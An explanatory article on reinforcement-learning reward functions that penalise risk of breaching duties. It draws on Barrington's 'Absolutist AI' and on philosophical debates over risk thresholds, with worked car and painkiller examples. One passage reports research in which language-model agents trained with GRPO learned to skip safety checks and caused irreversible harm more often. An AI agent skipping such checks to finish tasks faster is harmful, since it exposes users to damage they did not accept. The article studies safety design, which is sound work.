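# Reward functions that penalise accumulated risk of violating duties in reinforcement learning

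## What does it mean to punish an agent for risk rather than for harm?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries things out and adjusts its behaviour according to the numerical rewards it receives. Those rewards ordinarily depend on what happens, such as whether the agent wins a game, delivers a parcel or hits a pedestrian. A reward function that penalises accumulated risk of violating duties also deducts reward for the risk the agent took of breaching a duty, such as a duty not to kill anyone, even when nothing went wrong. These risks add up over time, so many small ones can incur as large a penalty as one big one.

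The explicit proposal comes from the philosopher Mitchell Barrington. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that designers should train AI systems with absolute constraints, prohibitions that hold however much good the forbidden act would do. The constraints are meant as a safety measure, so that a system whose goals turn out to be wrong will still not do certain things in pursuit of them. A few paragraphs of the paper sketch how reinforcement learning might instil such constraints, and Barrington's master's thesis, *Deontological decision theory* (2022), gives the fuller moral theory behind them. Most of what an engineer would need to build such a reward function comes from elsewhere, mainly from research on safe reinforcement learning, which had other aims.

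### How reinforcement learning works

At each time step the agent observes a state (such as the position on a board or a patient's symptoms), chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It chooses according to its policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in every state $s$. Bista (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent isn't given labelled examples of correct actions. It finds out only how much reward its own choice brought, often long after the choice that mattered.

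Because of that delay, the agent does not aim at the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at the start, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent maximises only the immediate reward.

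Bista gives the example of a drone that provides a network connection to people on the ground. It can collect a high reward now by hovering over a dense crowd of users, but its battery is low. If it flies off to recharge, it earns less for a while but can then continue working. An agent that maximises return can learn to recharge, while a greedy one stays over the crowd until its battery runs out and it crashes.

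Chance enters too, since the same action in the same state may turn out well or badly. The standard aim is therefore to find the policy with the highest expected return, averaging over everything that luck decides:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[G_0 \mid \pi\right]$$

Here $G_0$ is the return counted from the first step, for an agent that follows policy $\pi$ throughout.

This average already makes an ordinary agent sensitive to risk, in a way. Suppose an act leads to a disaster one time in ten, and the disaster carries a reward of −100. This takes 10 off the act's average reward, and after enough trials the agent will treat the act as that much worse. But the agent receives no penalty on the nine occasions in ten when the disaster doesn't happen.

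### Two kinds of penalty

A duty is a requirement not to do a certain kind of thing, and ordinary benefits are not supposed to outweigh it. The risk of violation is the probability, judged when the agent acts, that the act will violate a duty. If some duties are more serious than others, a trainer can weight that probability by severity, so that a 1% chance of killing a thousand people counts for more than a 1% chance of killing one.

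With these terms it is easy to write down two ways of discouraging violations. Let $v_t$ be 1 if a violation happens at step $t$ and 0 if not, let $\rho(s_t, a_t)$ be the risk of violation that action $a_t$ carries in state $s_t$, and let $\lambda$ set the size of the punishment. In place of the plain reward $r_t$, the trainer can give the agent either of these:

$$r_t - \lambda\, v_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_t - \lambda\, \rho(s_t, a_t)$$

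The deduction on the left is an outcome penalty, which applies only when the agent causes harm, while the one on the right is a risk penalty, which applies whenever the agent takes the risk, even if no violation follows. Accumulated risk is the sum of $\rho$ over a series of acts.

Outcome penalties are already in use, and their weakness shows up in practice. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that carry out harmless requests with software tools. Acting at once usually succeeds but occasionally does irreversible damage, while checking first slightly reduces the reward every time. On their benchmark SafeTask, a hidden hazard is present in 12.4% of episodes on average. The researchers trained three open models with GRPO, a common algorithm that maximises mean reward by comparing several attempts at the same task. All three became less safe after training.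 One of them, Qwen3-8B, caused harm in 91.6% of the hazardous SafeTask episodes before training and 99.7% after. On a second benchmark, CAPE-Bench, its rate of harm rose from 31.2% to 86.3%.

When Dong and colleagues multiplied the negative rewards by four and by eight, most hazardous episodes still ended in a violation. One reason is specific to GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group of attempts to a common spread. If one attempt in a group of eight incurs an enormous penalty for a violation, it scores about −2.65 after rescaling and each of the others scores about +0.38. Increasing the penalty further barely changes these scores. The researchers acknowledge that with unscaled rewards, a bigger penalty could favour checking. The other reason is more general. In a group with no violations, there is no penalty to increase, and the attempts that skipped the check score higher because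 they finished sooner, so the agent learns from those groups to skip it.

A risk penalty would apply to exactly those groups, if someone could say how risky it was to skip the check. Dong and colleagues instead gave the worst attempts in each group far more weight, which brought Qwen3-8B's harm rate down to 66.5% on SafeTask and to zero on CAPE-Bench. Their method still learns from outcomes, so it does not penalise an agent for taking a risk that happened to cause no harm.

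### Keeping reward and cost apart

Both penalties fold the thing to be avoided into the reward, where a large enough gain can cancel it. Bista's warning about this is blunt. If a collision costs 100 points, an agent may still choose to collide when it expects more than that elsewhere, or when the designer has scaled the number badly. Engineers who worry about this often keep two accounts. One records reward and the other records cost, and the agent may pursue the first only so long as the second stays under a limit. This is the constrained Markov decision process, a framework that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to work Altman published in 1999. In the version that *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses, which discounts both accounts, the problem is

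$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[G_0 \mid \pi\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C_0 \mid \pi\right] \le b$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $C_0 = c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots$ is the discounted total of those costs, and $b$ is the limit. There can be several costs, each with a limit of its own, as in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), so a designer could in principle give every duty a separate account.

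The cost $c_t$ can represent almost anything. The designer can set it to 1 when a violation happens, so that the constraint limits violations, or to the risk of violation, so that it limits risk. Much of the later engineering uses this framework because it is so flexible, but it matches the idea of a duty only loosely. The limit applies to an average over many runs, so a policy can satisfy it while some individual runs go far over. It also applies to a total, so one reckless act can pass if the agent behaves carefully the rest of the time. Finally, the discount factor gives later costs less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as a violation now, which is hard to justify if the violation is killing someone. Many benchmark tasks avoid this last problem by adding up costs over an episode without discounting.

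Bista treats a limit on expected cost as one of several notions of safety. Another is a requirement that the system never enter a certain state, and it generally calls for different methods.

### Barrington's painkiller

Barrington comes to the subject from moral philosophy. Absolutists in ethics hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do, so that no number of cured headaches could justify a killing. The trouble is that agents rarely know for certain whether an act will kill. A rule against acts that are sure to kill would permit wild gambles, and a rule against acts with any chance of killing would forbid driving to the shops. So the absolutist has to say something about risk. In the thesis, Barrington gives each possible outcome a "duty value", which measures how far the agent upholds or breaches its duties in that outcome; if killings add up in a straight line, an outcome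 with two killings has twice the negative duty value of an outcome with one. The average of these values, weighted by probability, is the act's expected duty value. When that figure is bad enough the act is off the table, and the agent picks the most beneficial of the acts that remain. (How bad is bad enough is a separate question with several rival answers.)

To train an agent to decide in this way, Barrington suggests a *risk-sensitive* reward function, which depends on both the value of the actual outcome and how much risk of violating its duties the agent took. The example is a painkiller that would relieve a patient's headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. An ordinary agent learns from results not to prescribe it, because the trainer rewards the agent when the headache goes and punishes it strongly when the patient dies. The trainer punishes an absolutist agent every time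 it prescribes the drug, even when the drug works, because the risk was unacceptable.

Barrington gives no numbers for this case, so the ones here are only an illustration of the contrast. Suppose a cure is worth 1 and a death −100, and a trainer who punishes risk instead of death deducts 50, half the penalty for a death, for each prescription.

| Reward for prescribing | Patient cured | Patient dies | Average |
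|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome penalty | +1 | −100 | −49.5 |
| Risk penalty | −49 | −50 | −49.5 |

(A trainer who followed Barrington to the letter would let the badness of the death itself count as well, which would push the lower figure for a death further down.)

Withholding the drug earns 0, so both agents end up withholding it. As Barrington notes, they learn the same lesson in different ways. They differ in what they learn from a single trial. An agent under the outcome penalty that tries the drug once has an even chance of receiving +1, and that result alone would favour prescribing it again. An agent under the risk penalty gets a negative reward on its first try, and the reward is nearly the same whatever happens to the patient. The painkiller case cannot settle whether this difference ever changes an agent's final policy or only how the agent reaches it.

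### Why punish a good result?

Punishing an agent even when its act turned out well looks perverse, and Barrington concedes that it is a substantial departure from orthodox training. The defence is that an absolutist can agree with everybody else about which outcomes are good, for example that curing a million headaches is better than curing one and that a death is bad, but still hold that an agent sometimes ought not to perform the act that would produce the best outcome. Reinforcement learning shapes an agent towards whatever earns reward. If reward measures the goodness of outcomes, training pulls the agent towards a forbidden act whenever that act would produce the best outcome. So the trainer has to base reward on what the agent ought to do, which in Barrington's words means "rewarding systems for doing what they ought to".

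On this view, the doctor who wrote the lucky prescription did wrong even though the patient is better off, because nobody could have known beforehand that this patient would live. The reward is based on the doctor's decision, given what could be known at the time.

The argument runs against the advice in the lecture slides for a standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, that a goal should state what the designer wants to achieve and leave open how to achieve it. A duty not to take certain risks largely concerns how the agent achieves its goal. Barrington replies that there is no deep reason why the technique cannot serve this purpose, and mathematically that seems right. A reward function can be any function of state and action, the risk of an act is such a function if the state holds enough information, and the learning algorithm treats the resulting number the same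 way whatever its source. The advice still has a practical point, because a designer who grades methods has to be right about them. If the painkiller had been estimated to be risky but was in fact harmless, an agent under an outcome penalty would discover from its patients that it was harmless, while one under a heavy risk penalty would go on refusing to give it until somebody corrected the estimate.

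How persuasive the defence is depends on whether the designer already wants an absolutist agent. A designer who thinks that enough benefit can justify any risk has no use for a reward that departs from the value of results, except perhaps as a training aid. Barrington argues for absolutist agents mainly on the grounds of safety, and that claim needs a separate argument.

Something close to a written-out risk penalty does exist, in work with a different purpose. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the utility of an action $a$ at time $t$ as

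$$R_t(a) = Y_t(a) - \beta \cdot HR(X_t; a, a')$$

where $Y_t(a)$ is the outcome, $HR$ is the harm rate of the action compared with a reference action $a'$, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how averse to risk the agent should be. The motivating problem is treatment that helps patients on average and leaves some of them worse off than a milder one would have. As in Barrington's sketch, the deduction depends on how likely harm was. But the harm in question is relative to an alternative treatment and breaches no duty as such, and $\beta$ is an open invitation to trade: for any fixed $\beta$, a good enough outcome makes up for the harm rate. An absolutist would want the trade to stop somewhere.

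### What the paper leaves out

*Absolutist AI* contains no reward formula, learning algorithm or experiment. Its formal part concerns how an absolutist should choose between acts, and Barrington describes even that as a simplified proof of concept. The training proposal is a paragraph of prose with one example, and anyone implementing it would have to make several decisions that it leaves open.

One question is whether the penalty should rise smoothly with risk or appear only above a threshold. Barrington first says that reward should be sensitive to how much risk the agent took, which suggests a sliding scale, but then says that the trainer punishes the painkiller for its "unacceptable level of risk", which suggests a threshold. An agent trained on a sliding scale loses a little reward every time it drives to the shops, while one trained with a threshold loses none if it drives carefully,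 so the two may learn to behave differently.

A fixed deduction can make a constraint absolute only if it exceeds the largest benefit the agent could gain. If the headache cure were replaced with a benefit worth 1,000 and the deduction stayed at 50, prescribing would average +450, and the agent would prescribe. Barrington clearly intends an absolute constraint, since in a later passage the trainer punishes too great a risk of killing *irrespective of the reward*, but the paper does not say how to construct a penalty that achieves this.

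Accumulated risk barely features in the training proposal. Barrington raises it in a footnote to the decision theory, about an agent that splits one certain killing into a series of acts, each with a small chance of killing, so that each act looks permissible on its own. Barrington suggests allowing the agent less further risk once it has taken some. Combining this suggestion with the risk-sensitive reward gives a reward function that penalises accumulated risk, but Barrington does not explicitly combine them.

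Barrington also offers a second design, which avoids the question of how large a penalty to set. It consists of two modules, a *maximizer* and a *vetoer*. The maximizer is an ordinary reinforcement learner, but it can act on the world only through the vetoer, which has learned to recognise unacceptable risks and blocks acts that involve them. Since a vetoed act earns nothing, the maximizer should learn to propose only acts that the vetoer will allow. Barrington mentions that other researchers had already used a similar architecture successfully in limited settings, which was not true of the risk-sensitive reward at the time.

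Both designs require someone, or some part of the system, to know how risky an act is. Barrington notes in another footnote that agents ordinarily learn about risk from how often things go wrong, so an absolutist agent may have to learn the relevant probabilities before training can teach it to respond to them. In the painkiller example, the agent would have to learn the 50% probability in some way other than by giving the drug to patients.

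## How much risk of breaching a duty is too much?

Whoever designs a risk penalty has to decide how much risk of breaching a duty makes an action absolutely prohibited, and how the agent should treat risks above and below that threshold. Most people would forbid an agent to prescribe a painkiller that kills half the patients who take it, but would allow it to drive to the shops, so the threshold must lie somewhere between these cases. Philosophers have argued over the question for decades, mostly as an objection to absolutism. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, credits Shelly Kagan with a version of the objection in which an absolutist must count all risks as wrongful, or none, or only those above some arbitrary threshold.

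### Three answers

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers a duty that forbids acts of a certain kind whatever the consequences, and an act that has probability $p$ of being of that kind.

One answer is to forbid the act whenever $p$ is above zero, but then hardly anything would be permissible. Any act might break a promise that the agent has forgotten making, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid every act. An absolute duty not to kill would have much the same effect. In a passage that Barrington quotes, Kagan describes an agent who must "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move" for fear of raising the chance of killing someone.

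Another answer is to forbid the act only when $p$ equals 1, but then the duty would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. It would not forbid firing into a crowd, for example, because the shot might miss.

That leaves a threshold probability between 0 and 1. Below it, good enough consequences can justify the act, and above it nothing can. Huemer rejects this answer too, mainly because two acts can each fall below the threshold while their combined risk exceeds it, which is part of the problem of how risks add up over time. Even for a single act, someone has to choose the threshold. For example, a court with an absolute duty not to knowingly punish the innocent could convict nobody if it required certainty of guilt, but the duty doesn't specify how much less confidence is enough.

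Huemer would rather give up the absolute duty. If a sure violation counts against an act with some finite weight $W$, then a probability $p$ of violation counts against it with weight $p \times W$. This is the same as the sliding-scale risk penalty $\lambda\rho$, with $W$ in place of $\lambda$. If a killing weighs 10 million units, a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing counts for 1,000 against an act and a 50% risk counts for 5 million, so a benefit of 6 million would justify the lethal painkiller. Huemer regards this as a small concession, since a duty can weigh so much that only extreme circumstances override it, and doubts that there is any evidence for the stricter view. A designer who worries about an agent with mistaken goals has a reason to want a stricter rule, because such an agent might wrongly believe that it has found a benefit of 6 million.

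### Five cars

Barrington thinks an absolutist can set a risk threshold and still keep the duty absolute, provided the rule for applying the threshold is a good one. Barrington tests candidate rules on cases in which Gary is late for work and has an absolute duty not to kill. Unsafe Car is so dangerous that no benefit of getting to work could justify driving it. Safe Car is well maintained, and Gary may drive it although doing so carries a slightly higher risk of killing someone than staying at home. Nuclear Car is as unlikely to crash as Safe Car is to kill, but its battery powers the safety system for the world's nuclear weapons, and a crash would kill billions, so Gary should prefer Safe Car. Autonomous Car drives itself and is far safer than Safe Car at no extra cost, so Gary should prefer it to Safe Car.

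The Carbon Car example tests whether a rule can rank several duties. Gary also has a duty to save lives, which ranks below the duty not to kill and above ordinary benefits such as money. Carbon Car removes enough carbon from the air to save one life per trip, and it costs a dollar more to drive than Safe Car. Gary should pay the dollar, even if he runs a charity and his arrival at work will save five million other people whichever car he takes.

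### Infinite penalties and ignored risks

The simplest way to make a duty absolute is to give a killing a value of minus infinity. No benefit can make up for that, so Gary leaves Unsafe Car in the garage. But infinity times any positive probability is still infinity, so Safe Car scores minus infinity as well. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives the example of a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure the disease, and their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and 1 in 10 million. The doctor plainly ought to choose the safest, yet all three score minus infinity, and so does giving no medicine. A rule that selects the highest score permits every act that ties for it, so when every option carries some risk of killing, the infinite penalty permits them all.

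A popular repair, called discounting, treats any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold as if it could not happen. Gary may then drive Safe Car, because the chance of a death is small enough to ignore, but still may not drive Unsafe Car. However, he no longer has any reason to prefer Autonomous Car to Safe Car, since he ignores the risk in both. He also has no reason to avoid Nuclear Car, since he ignores its small chance of killing billions.

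Discounting also makes the verdict depend on how finely the outcomes are described. Barrington imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. Both ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will kill 100 civilians, and because 0.4% is over the threshold, he may not fire. If Doris's missile goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Each outcome has a probability of 0.2%, so she ignores both and fires. Yet the expected number of deaths is 0.4 in both cases.

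Smith extends the problem with an example of 10 million pills, ten of them poisonous and the rest painkillers. Suppose the rule ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 in 5 million. If "someone takes a poisonous pill" is one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million and it counts. If each pill is a separate outcome, each poisoning has a probability of 1 in 10 million and none of them counts. But then none of the painkiller outcomes counts either, so no outcomes remain and the rule gives no answer. One repair is to compare each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome, so that at least one outcome always counts, but Smith shows that finer descriptions can still change the verdict. This would be a practical hazard for a trained agent, because an engineer who gave it a more detailed model of the world could make dangerous acts permissible even though the risks were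 unchanged.

### Ranking duties first, or capping benefits

Lexicographic ordering avoids infinities by keeping two scores and comparing the second only when the first scores are equal, much as a dictionary orders words by their letters. In Smith's notation a death scores $\langle -1, 0 \rangle$ and a headache $\langle 0, -1 \rangle$, and an act's expected score is the probability-weighted average in each position. The doctor now has to choose the safest medicine, as she should. Gary rightly prefers Safe Car to Nuclear Car and Autonomous Car to both. But he prefers staying at home to all of them, because any difference in the risk of killing, however small, decides the choice regardless of the benefits. Barrington notes that he would presumably stay there until he starved. Combining the ordering with discounting makes Gary willing to leave home, but it brings back discounting's faults.

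Another approach, which Barrington credits to Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), puts a ceiling on the total value of benefits. Suppose a killing counts as −10 million, and the total value of all ordinary benefits approaches 1,000 without ever reaching it, so that each further cured headache adds less than the one before. A risk of killing above 1 in 10,000 is then an expected loss of more than 1,000, which no quantity of benefits can outweigh. Under this rule, Gary needs no separate threshold, ignores no probabilities, and gets the first four cars right. It is also the easiest of the rules to write as a reward function, because the ceiling keeps benefits from outgrowing a fixed deduction.

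The ceiling fails in Carbon Car. Suppose the first life saved counts for 1 million, and the total value of saved lives stays below 5 million so that no number of them can justify more than an even chance of killing. The next 4,999,999 lives share the remaining 4 million, an average of about 0.8 each, and the life after those counts for even less. If a dollar counts for 1, Gary keeps the dollar and lets that extra person die.

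Smith objects on similar grounds that diminishing values treat one person's wellbeing as worth less than another's. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach defends the ceiling by arguing that the worth of doing good depends partly on what wrong the agent does in the process. On that account, benefits need to shrink only when they compete with a duty. The Carbon Car example may then count less against the ceiling than Barrington supposes, because Carbon Car and Safe Car are equally likely to kill someone. But a designer would need a rule for when the ceiling applies.

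| Rule | Unsafe | Safe | Nuclear | Autonomous | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite disvalue | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Infinite disvalue with discounting | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Lexicographic ordering | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| Lexicographic ordering with discounting | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Bounded benefits | right | right | right | right | wrong |

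According to the thesis, lexicographic ordering with discounting gives the right answer on Nuclear Car because it scores billions of deaths as worse than one. But the rule lets Gary drive Safe Car only if he ignores a risk with that low a probability, and he then has to ignore the equally improbable risk in Nuclear Car. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington makes the same objection to discounting in general.

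### Filtered Maximization

Barrington calls his own rule Filtered Maximization: the agent first discards every act whose expected duty value falls below a threshold, then picks the best of the rest. In symbols, the expected duty value of an act $a$ is

$$D(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, d(o)$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent performs act $a$, and $d(o)$ is that outcome's duty value. The second step counts possible violations as well as benefits.

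If killing one person counts as −10 million, breaking a promise counts as −10,000, and the threshold is −1,000, the agent may run a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 of killing one person, or up to 1 in 10 of breaking a promise. For an act that might kill two people, the limit is 1 in 20,000. (The thesis gives 1 in 5,000, which is a mistake, because that risk would count as −4,000.) Risks of breaching different duties are added together, so a 1 in 20,000 risk of killing one person and a 1 in 20 risk of breaking a promise together reach the threshold exactly.

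The thesis says of Unsafe Car only that its risk is above 1 in 10,000. If it is 1 in 1,000, the first four cars come out like this:

| Car | Chance of killing | Deaths | Expected duty value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | −10,000 | discard |
| Safe | 1 in 1 million | 1 | −10 | keep |
| Nuclear | 1 in 1 million | 8 billion | −80 billion | discard |
| Autonomous | 1 in 10 billion | 1 | −0.001 | keep |

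Nuclear Car would pass only if its chance of crashing were below 1 in 80 trillion. Safe Car and Autonomous Car both pass. Because killing is bad as well as forbidden, the second step still favours Autonomous Car by just under 10 units. Splitting an outcome into finer ones doesn't change the result, because the parts add up to the same expectation. Boris and Doris both face an expected duty value of −4 million, and neither may fire.

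Under Filtered Maximization, a risk penalty would have both a sliding scale and a threshold. Below the threshold, the penalty is the same $p \times W$ that Huemer recommends. A 1 in 10,001 risk of killing carries a penalty of just under 1,000 units, which a larger benefit can outweigh, but no benefit can justify a risk of 1 in 9,999. A trainer could reproduce this by deducting 10 million times the risk from every act's reward and removing acts beyond the threshold from the agent's options. Choosing this way breaks some standard axioms of decision theory, which affects what an agent can learn from an ordinary reward.

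For Carbon Car, Barrington adds a filter for each rank of duty. The filter for the lower-ranking duty to save lives also counts killings, so a small gain on that duty cannot decide the choice when the higher duty weighs strongly against it. Safe Car and Carbon Car both pass the filter for killing. Safe Car then scores about 5 trillion for saving five million lives, and Carbon Car scores 1 million more. Gary drives Carbon Car unless the second threshold is high enough to exclude both.

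This success depends on the price being only a dollar. If Carbon Car cost $2 million more to drive, both cars could still pass both filters, and in the final step 2 million units of money would outweigh 1 million units of life. Barrington says that a duty to save lives should take precedence over any amount of ordinary benefit, but Filtered Maximization does not ensure this for acts that clear the threshold. It guarantees a minimum of respect for each duty and lets the agent weigh the duty against other benefits once that minimum is met. Gary can drive at all only because the method allows this trade-off for the duty not to kill.

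A designer still has to choose the threshold. In the example, the ratio of −1,000 to −10 million sets it at 1 in 10,000, but Barrington uses these numbers only to show how the rule works, and the designer would have to find better ones.

### When every option is too risky

Filtered Maximization gives no answer if every available act falls below the threshold, and Barrington leaves the matter open. A trained agent needs an answer, because doing nothing is also an act and may be dangerous. A driverless car on a motorway with failing brakes, for example, might have no option that meets the threshold. Lee-Stronach proves that any rule that prohibits acts based only on their own possible outcomes, without comparing them with the alternatives, must treat two prohibited acts alike even when one is less wrongful and otherwise just as good.

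The rule in *Absolutist AI* does compare acts. The agent rounds each act's expected duty value (which the paper calls deontic weight) to the nearest multiple of some number $n$, prefers the act with the highest rounded figure, and breaks ties by ordinary expected value. With $n$ set at 2,000, everything between −1,000 and 1,000 rounds to zero, so Gary gets the same results as before for the first four cars. The two rules differ when no act rounds to zero. Barrington describes a choice between two acts that both carry too great a risk of killing, where act A is very slightly riskier than act B but would cure billions of headaches.

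Suppose act A has a 1,001 in a million chance of killing one person but would cure some headaches, while act B has a 1,000 in a million chance of killing one person. The expected duty value is −10,010 for A and −10,000 for B. Filtering rules out both acts. Under lexicographic ordering with discounting, the agent must choose B, however many headaches A would cure. With rounding, both acts have a duty value of −10,000, so the agent chooses A because of the headaches it would cure. If the two acts had the same benefits, the agent would choose B, because a killing also lowers expected value and B is slightly less likely to cause one.

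When a tiny difference in risk crosses a rounding boundary, no benefit can justify the higher risk. For example, risks of 1,099 and 1,101 in a million come to −10,990 and −11,010, which round to −10,000 and −12,000. Barrington welcomes this, arguing that an agent which always let benefits justify extra risk would just be maximising expected value. But the boundaries are arbitrary, and at high levels of risk they are close together relative to the risk itself. With steps of 2,000, an agent forced to choose between a 50% and a 50.04% chance of killing someone has to take the lower one, whatever benefit it gives up, which is nearly as extreme as the rule that Barrington criticises. The paper allows $n$ to vary with context, so the steps could be wider, but it does not explain how to set them.

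### Doubts about multiplying

Both of Barrington's rules multiply the seriousness of a violation by its probability. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that people who believe in duties have no good reason to do this. This criticism covers any view that sets each duty's risk threshold by its seriousness, including Filtered Maximization, which has limits of 1 in 10,000 for killing and 1 in 10 for breaking a promise.

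Tenenbaum accepts that risk matters. Suppose a truck driver could save days by cutting across farmland where children often play, and the children are too short for the driver to see. The driver may not do this just to sell wheat. During the harvest, when parents strictly keep the children away, a driver carrying food to a famine may be required to take the short cut. These cases don't show that wrongness rises in proportion to risk. Multiplying by the probability makes sense for someone who wants as much of a thing as possible, as an investor wants returns, but a duty isn't a quantity to maximise. If lying is wrong because it shows disrespect, a 10% chance of saying something false doesn't necessarily show a tenth as much disrespect.

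Tenenbaum's alternative treats endangering someone as a different kind of act from killing, with its own rule. One may not kill, may endanger a life only for a very significant good, and may impose trivial risks for small goods. Probability alone does not determine which rule applies. Shooting at a man from ten metres counts as endangering him, and driving a passenger home does not, even if the person doing both is such a mediocre driver and terrible shot that the drive is more likely to kill.

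Sharp thresholds look odd on this view as well. If it is wrong to shoot at an attacker because a bystander is running towards the line of fire, it should still be wrong after the shooter moves the gun a millimetre and becomes very slightly less likely to hit the bystander. But any exact threshold implies that, in some case, moving the gun a millimetre makes it permissible to shoot.

Tenenbaum admits that a complicated enough formula might reproduce all the right verdicts, but objects that it would not explain them. This objection is weaker in engineering than in ethics, since a trainer can use a formula that gives the right verdicts without explaining them. The shooting case is harder to dismiss, because no function of the probability of death alone can distinguish it from the lift home. A designer who shares Tenenbaum's judgement would have to give the reward function information about the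 kind of act the agent is performing, perhaps from a classifier trained to recognise endangerment.

Smith keeps probabilities but changes the test for which risks an agent may ignore. Under this proposal, an agent may ignore a risk if the outcome would be abnormal, meaning it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a sound car kills someone on a short trip to the pharmacy, something must have gone wrong, such as a sudden blackout or sabotaged brakes. If someone picks a random pill from a pile that contains one poisonous pill and gets that one, no special explanation is needed. So the agent may drive to the pharmacy at a risk of 1 in 10 million, but may not hand a friend a random pill even at a risk of 1 in a billion.

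Dividing an outcome into smaller ones no longer removes the danger from consideration. "A or B" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so getting a particular one of ten poisonous pills is as normal a result as getting any of the ten. After setting aside the abnormal outcomes, the agent weighs the rest by probability and ranks acts lexicographically.

The car cases are still a problem for this rule. A fatal crash in a well-maintained car is abnormal whether it kills one person or billions, so Gary could ignore it in Nuclear Car. Smith would answer that the cut-off for abnormality can become stricter as the stakes rise, and that an agent is permitted, but not obliged, to ignore negligible risks. The rule is also hard to apply in practice, because Smith gives only axioms for ranking outcomes by abnormality. An agent can estimate probabilities from how often things go wrong, but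 Smith gives no way to learn the ranking from experience. Worse, Smith concedes that an outcome can be both abnormal and highly probable, so a reward function that followed this rule could let an agent run a high risk of killing someone without penalty.

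## When does punishing risk teach something different from punishing harm?

Punishing risk teaches something different from punishing harm when the risk penalty is not proportional to the true probability of violation, for example because the trainer sets a threshold. In the simplest case the penalty is proportional, and it reduces every policy's average return by as much as an outcome penalty of the same weight would. An agent that maximises expected return should therefore end up behaving the same way under either. In the painkiller example, prescribing averaged −49.5 under both penalties.

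### Equal averages

The proof is short. Since $v_t$ is 1 when a violation happens and 0 otherwise, the risk $\rho(s,a)$ is the average of $v_t$ over all the occasions on which the agent performs act $a$ in state $s$. Under any policy $\pi$, the average penalty at step $t$ is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda v_t \mid \pi] = \sum_{s,a} P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)\;\lambda\,\rho(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\lambda\,\rho(s_t,a_t) \mid \pi]$$

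Because these averages are equal at each step, their discounted sums over time are equal too. Neither penalty changes how the environment responds to the agent, so every policy has the same expected return under both, and the same policies are optimal.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the general operation. They let the reward $R(s,a,s')$ depend on the state $s'$ that an act leads to. The value of an act under policy $\pi$ is then

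$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\pi(s')\right]$$

where $V_\pi(s')$ is the expected return from $s'$ onwards. The reward enters this equation only through its average over $s'$. A trainer can raise the reward for one result of an act and lower it for another, and if the average stays the same, no policy gains or loses. Moving from an outcome penalty to a proportional risk penalty does exactly this: the trainer deducts less when the patient dies and more when the patient lives.

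Suppose a delivery robot makes one trip after another. The short route earns 10 per trip and carries a 2% chance of injuring a pedestrian, while the long route earns 8 and endangers nobody. With $\lambda = 200$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the figures are:

| Route and penalty | Reward per trip | Average | Standard deviation | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, outcome penalty | 10, or −190 after an injury | 6 | 28 | 600 |
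| Short, risk penalty | 6 | 6 | 0 | 600 |
| Long, either penalty | 8 | 8 | 0 | 800 |

The robot should take the long route under both penalties, but it learns this much faster under the risk penalty. Under the outcome penalty, the short route looks better until somebody is injured, and there is an even chance that the robot's first 34 trips on that route injure nobody. It needs about 800 trips to shrink the statistical error in its average to half the gap between the routes, and it would injure about 16 people in those trips. Under the risk penalty one trip is enough, but only because somebody has already told the trainer about the 2% risk of injury.

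Engineers use the same substitution to speed up learning when rewards are noisy. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains a separate network to predict the reward, then updates the agent's value estimates with the prediction instead of the reward the agent received. Applying this method to an outcome penalty would produce something close to a proportional risk penalty, but the predictor would still have to learn from injuries.

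A risk penalty and a harm penalty with the same average are equivalent only for learners that maximise average return. GRPO's rescaling weakens a rare large penalty but not a small steady one, so under GRPO the two penalties can lead to different policies.

If a trainer applying Barrington's proposal simply adds up the agent's risk, the total is the expected number of violations, so a penalty proportional to it gives the agent no incentive that an ordinary outcome penalty lacks. A trainer who punishes both the risk of a death and the death itself, each in proportion, could create the same incentives with a larger outcome penalty alone.

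### What breaks the equality

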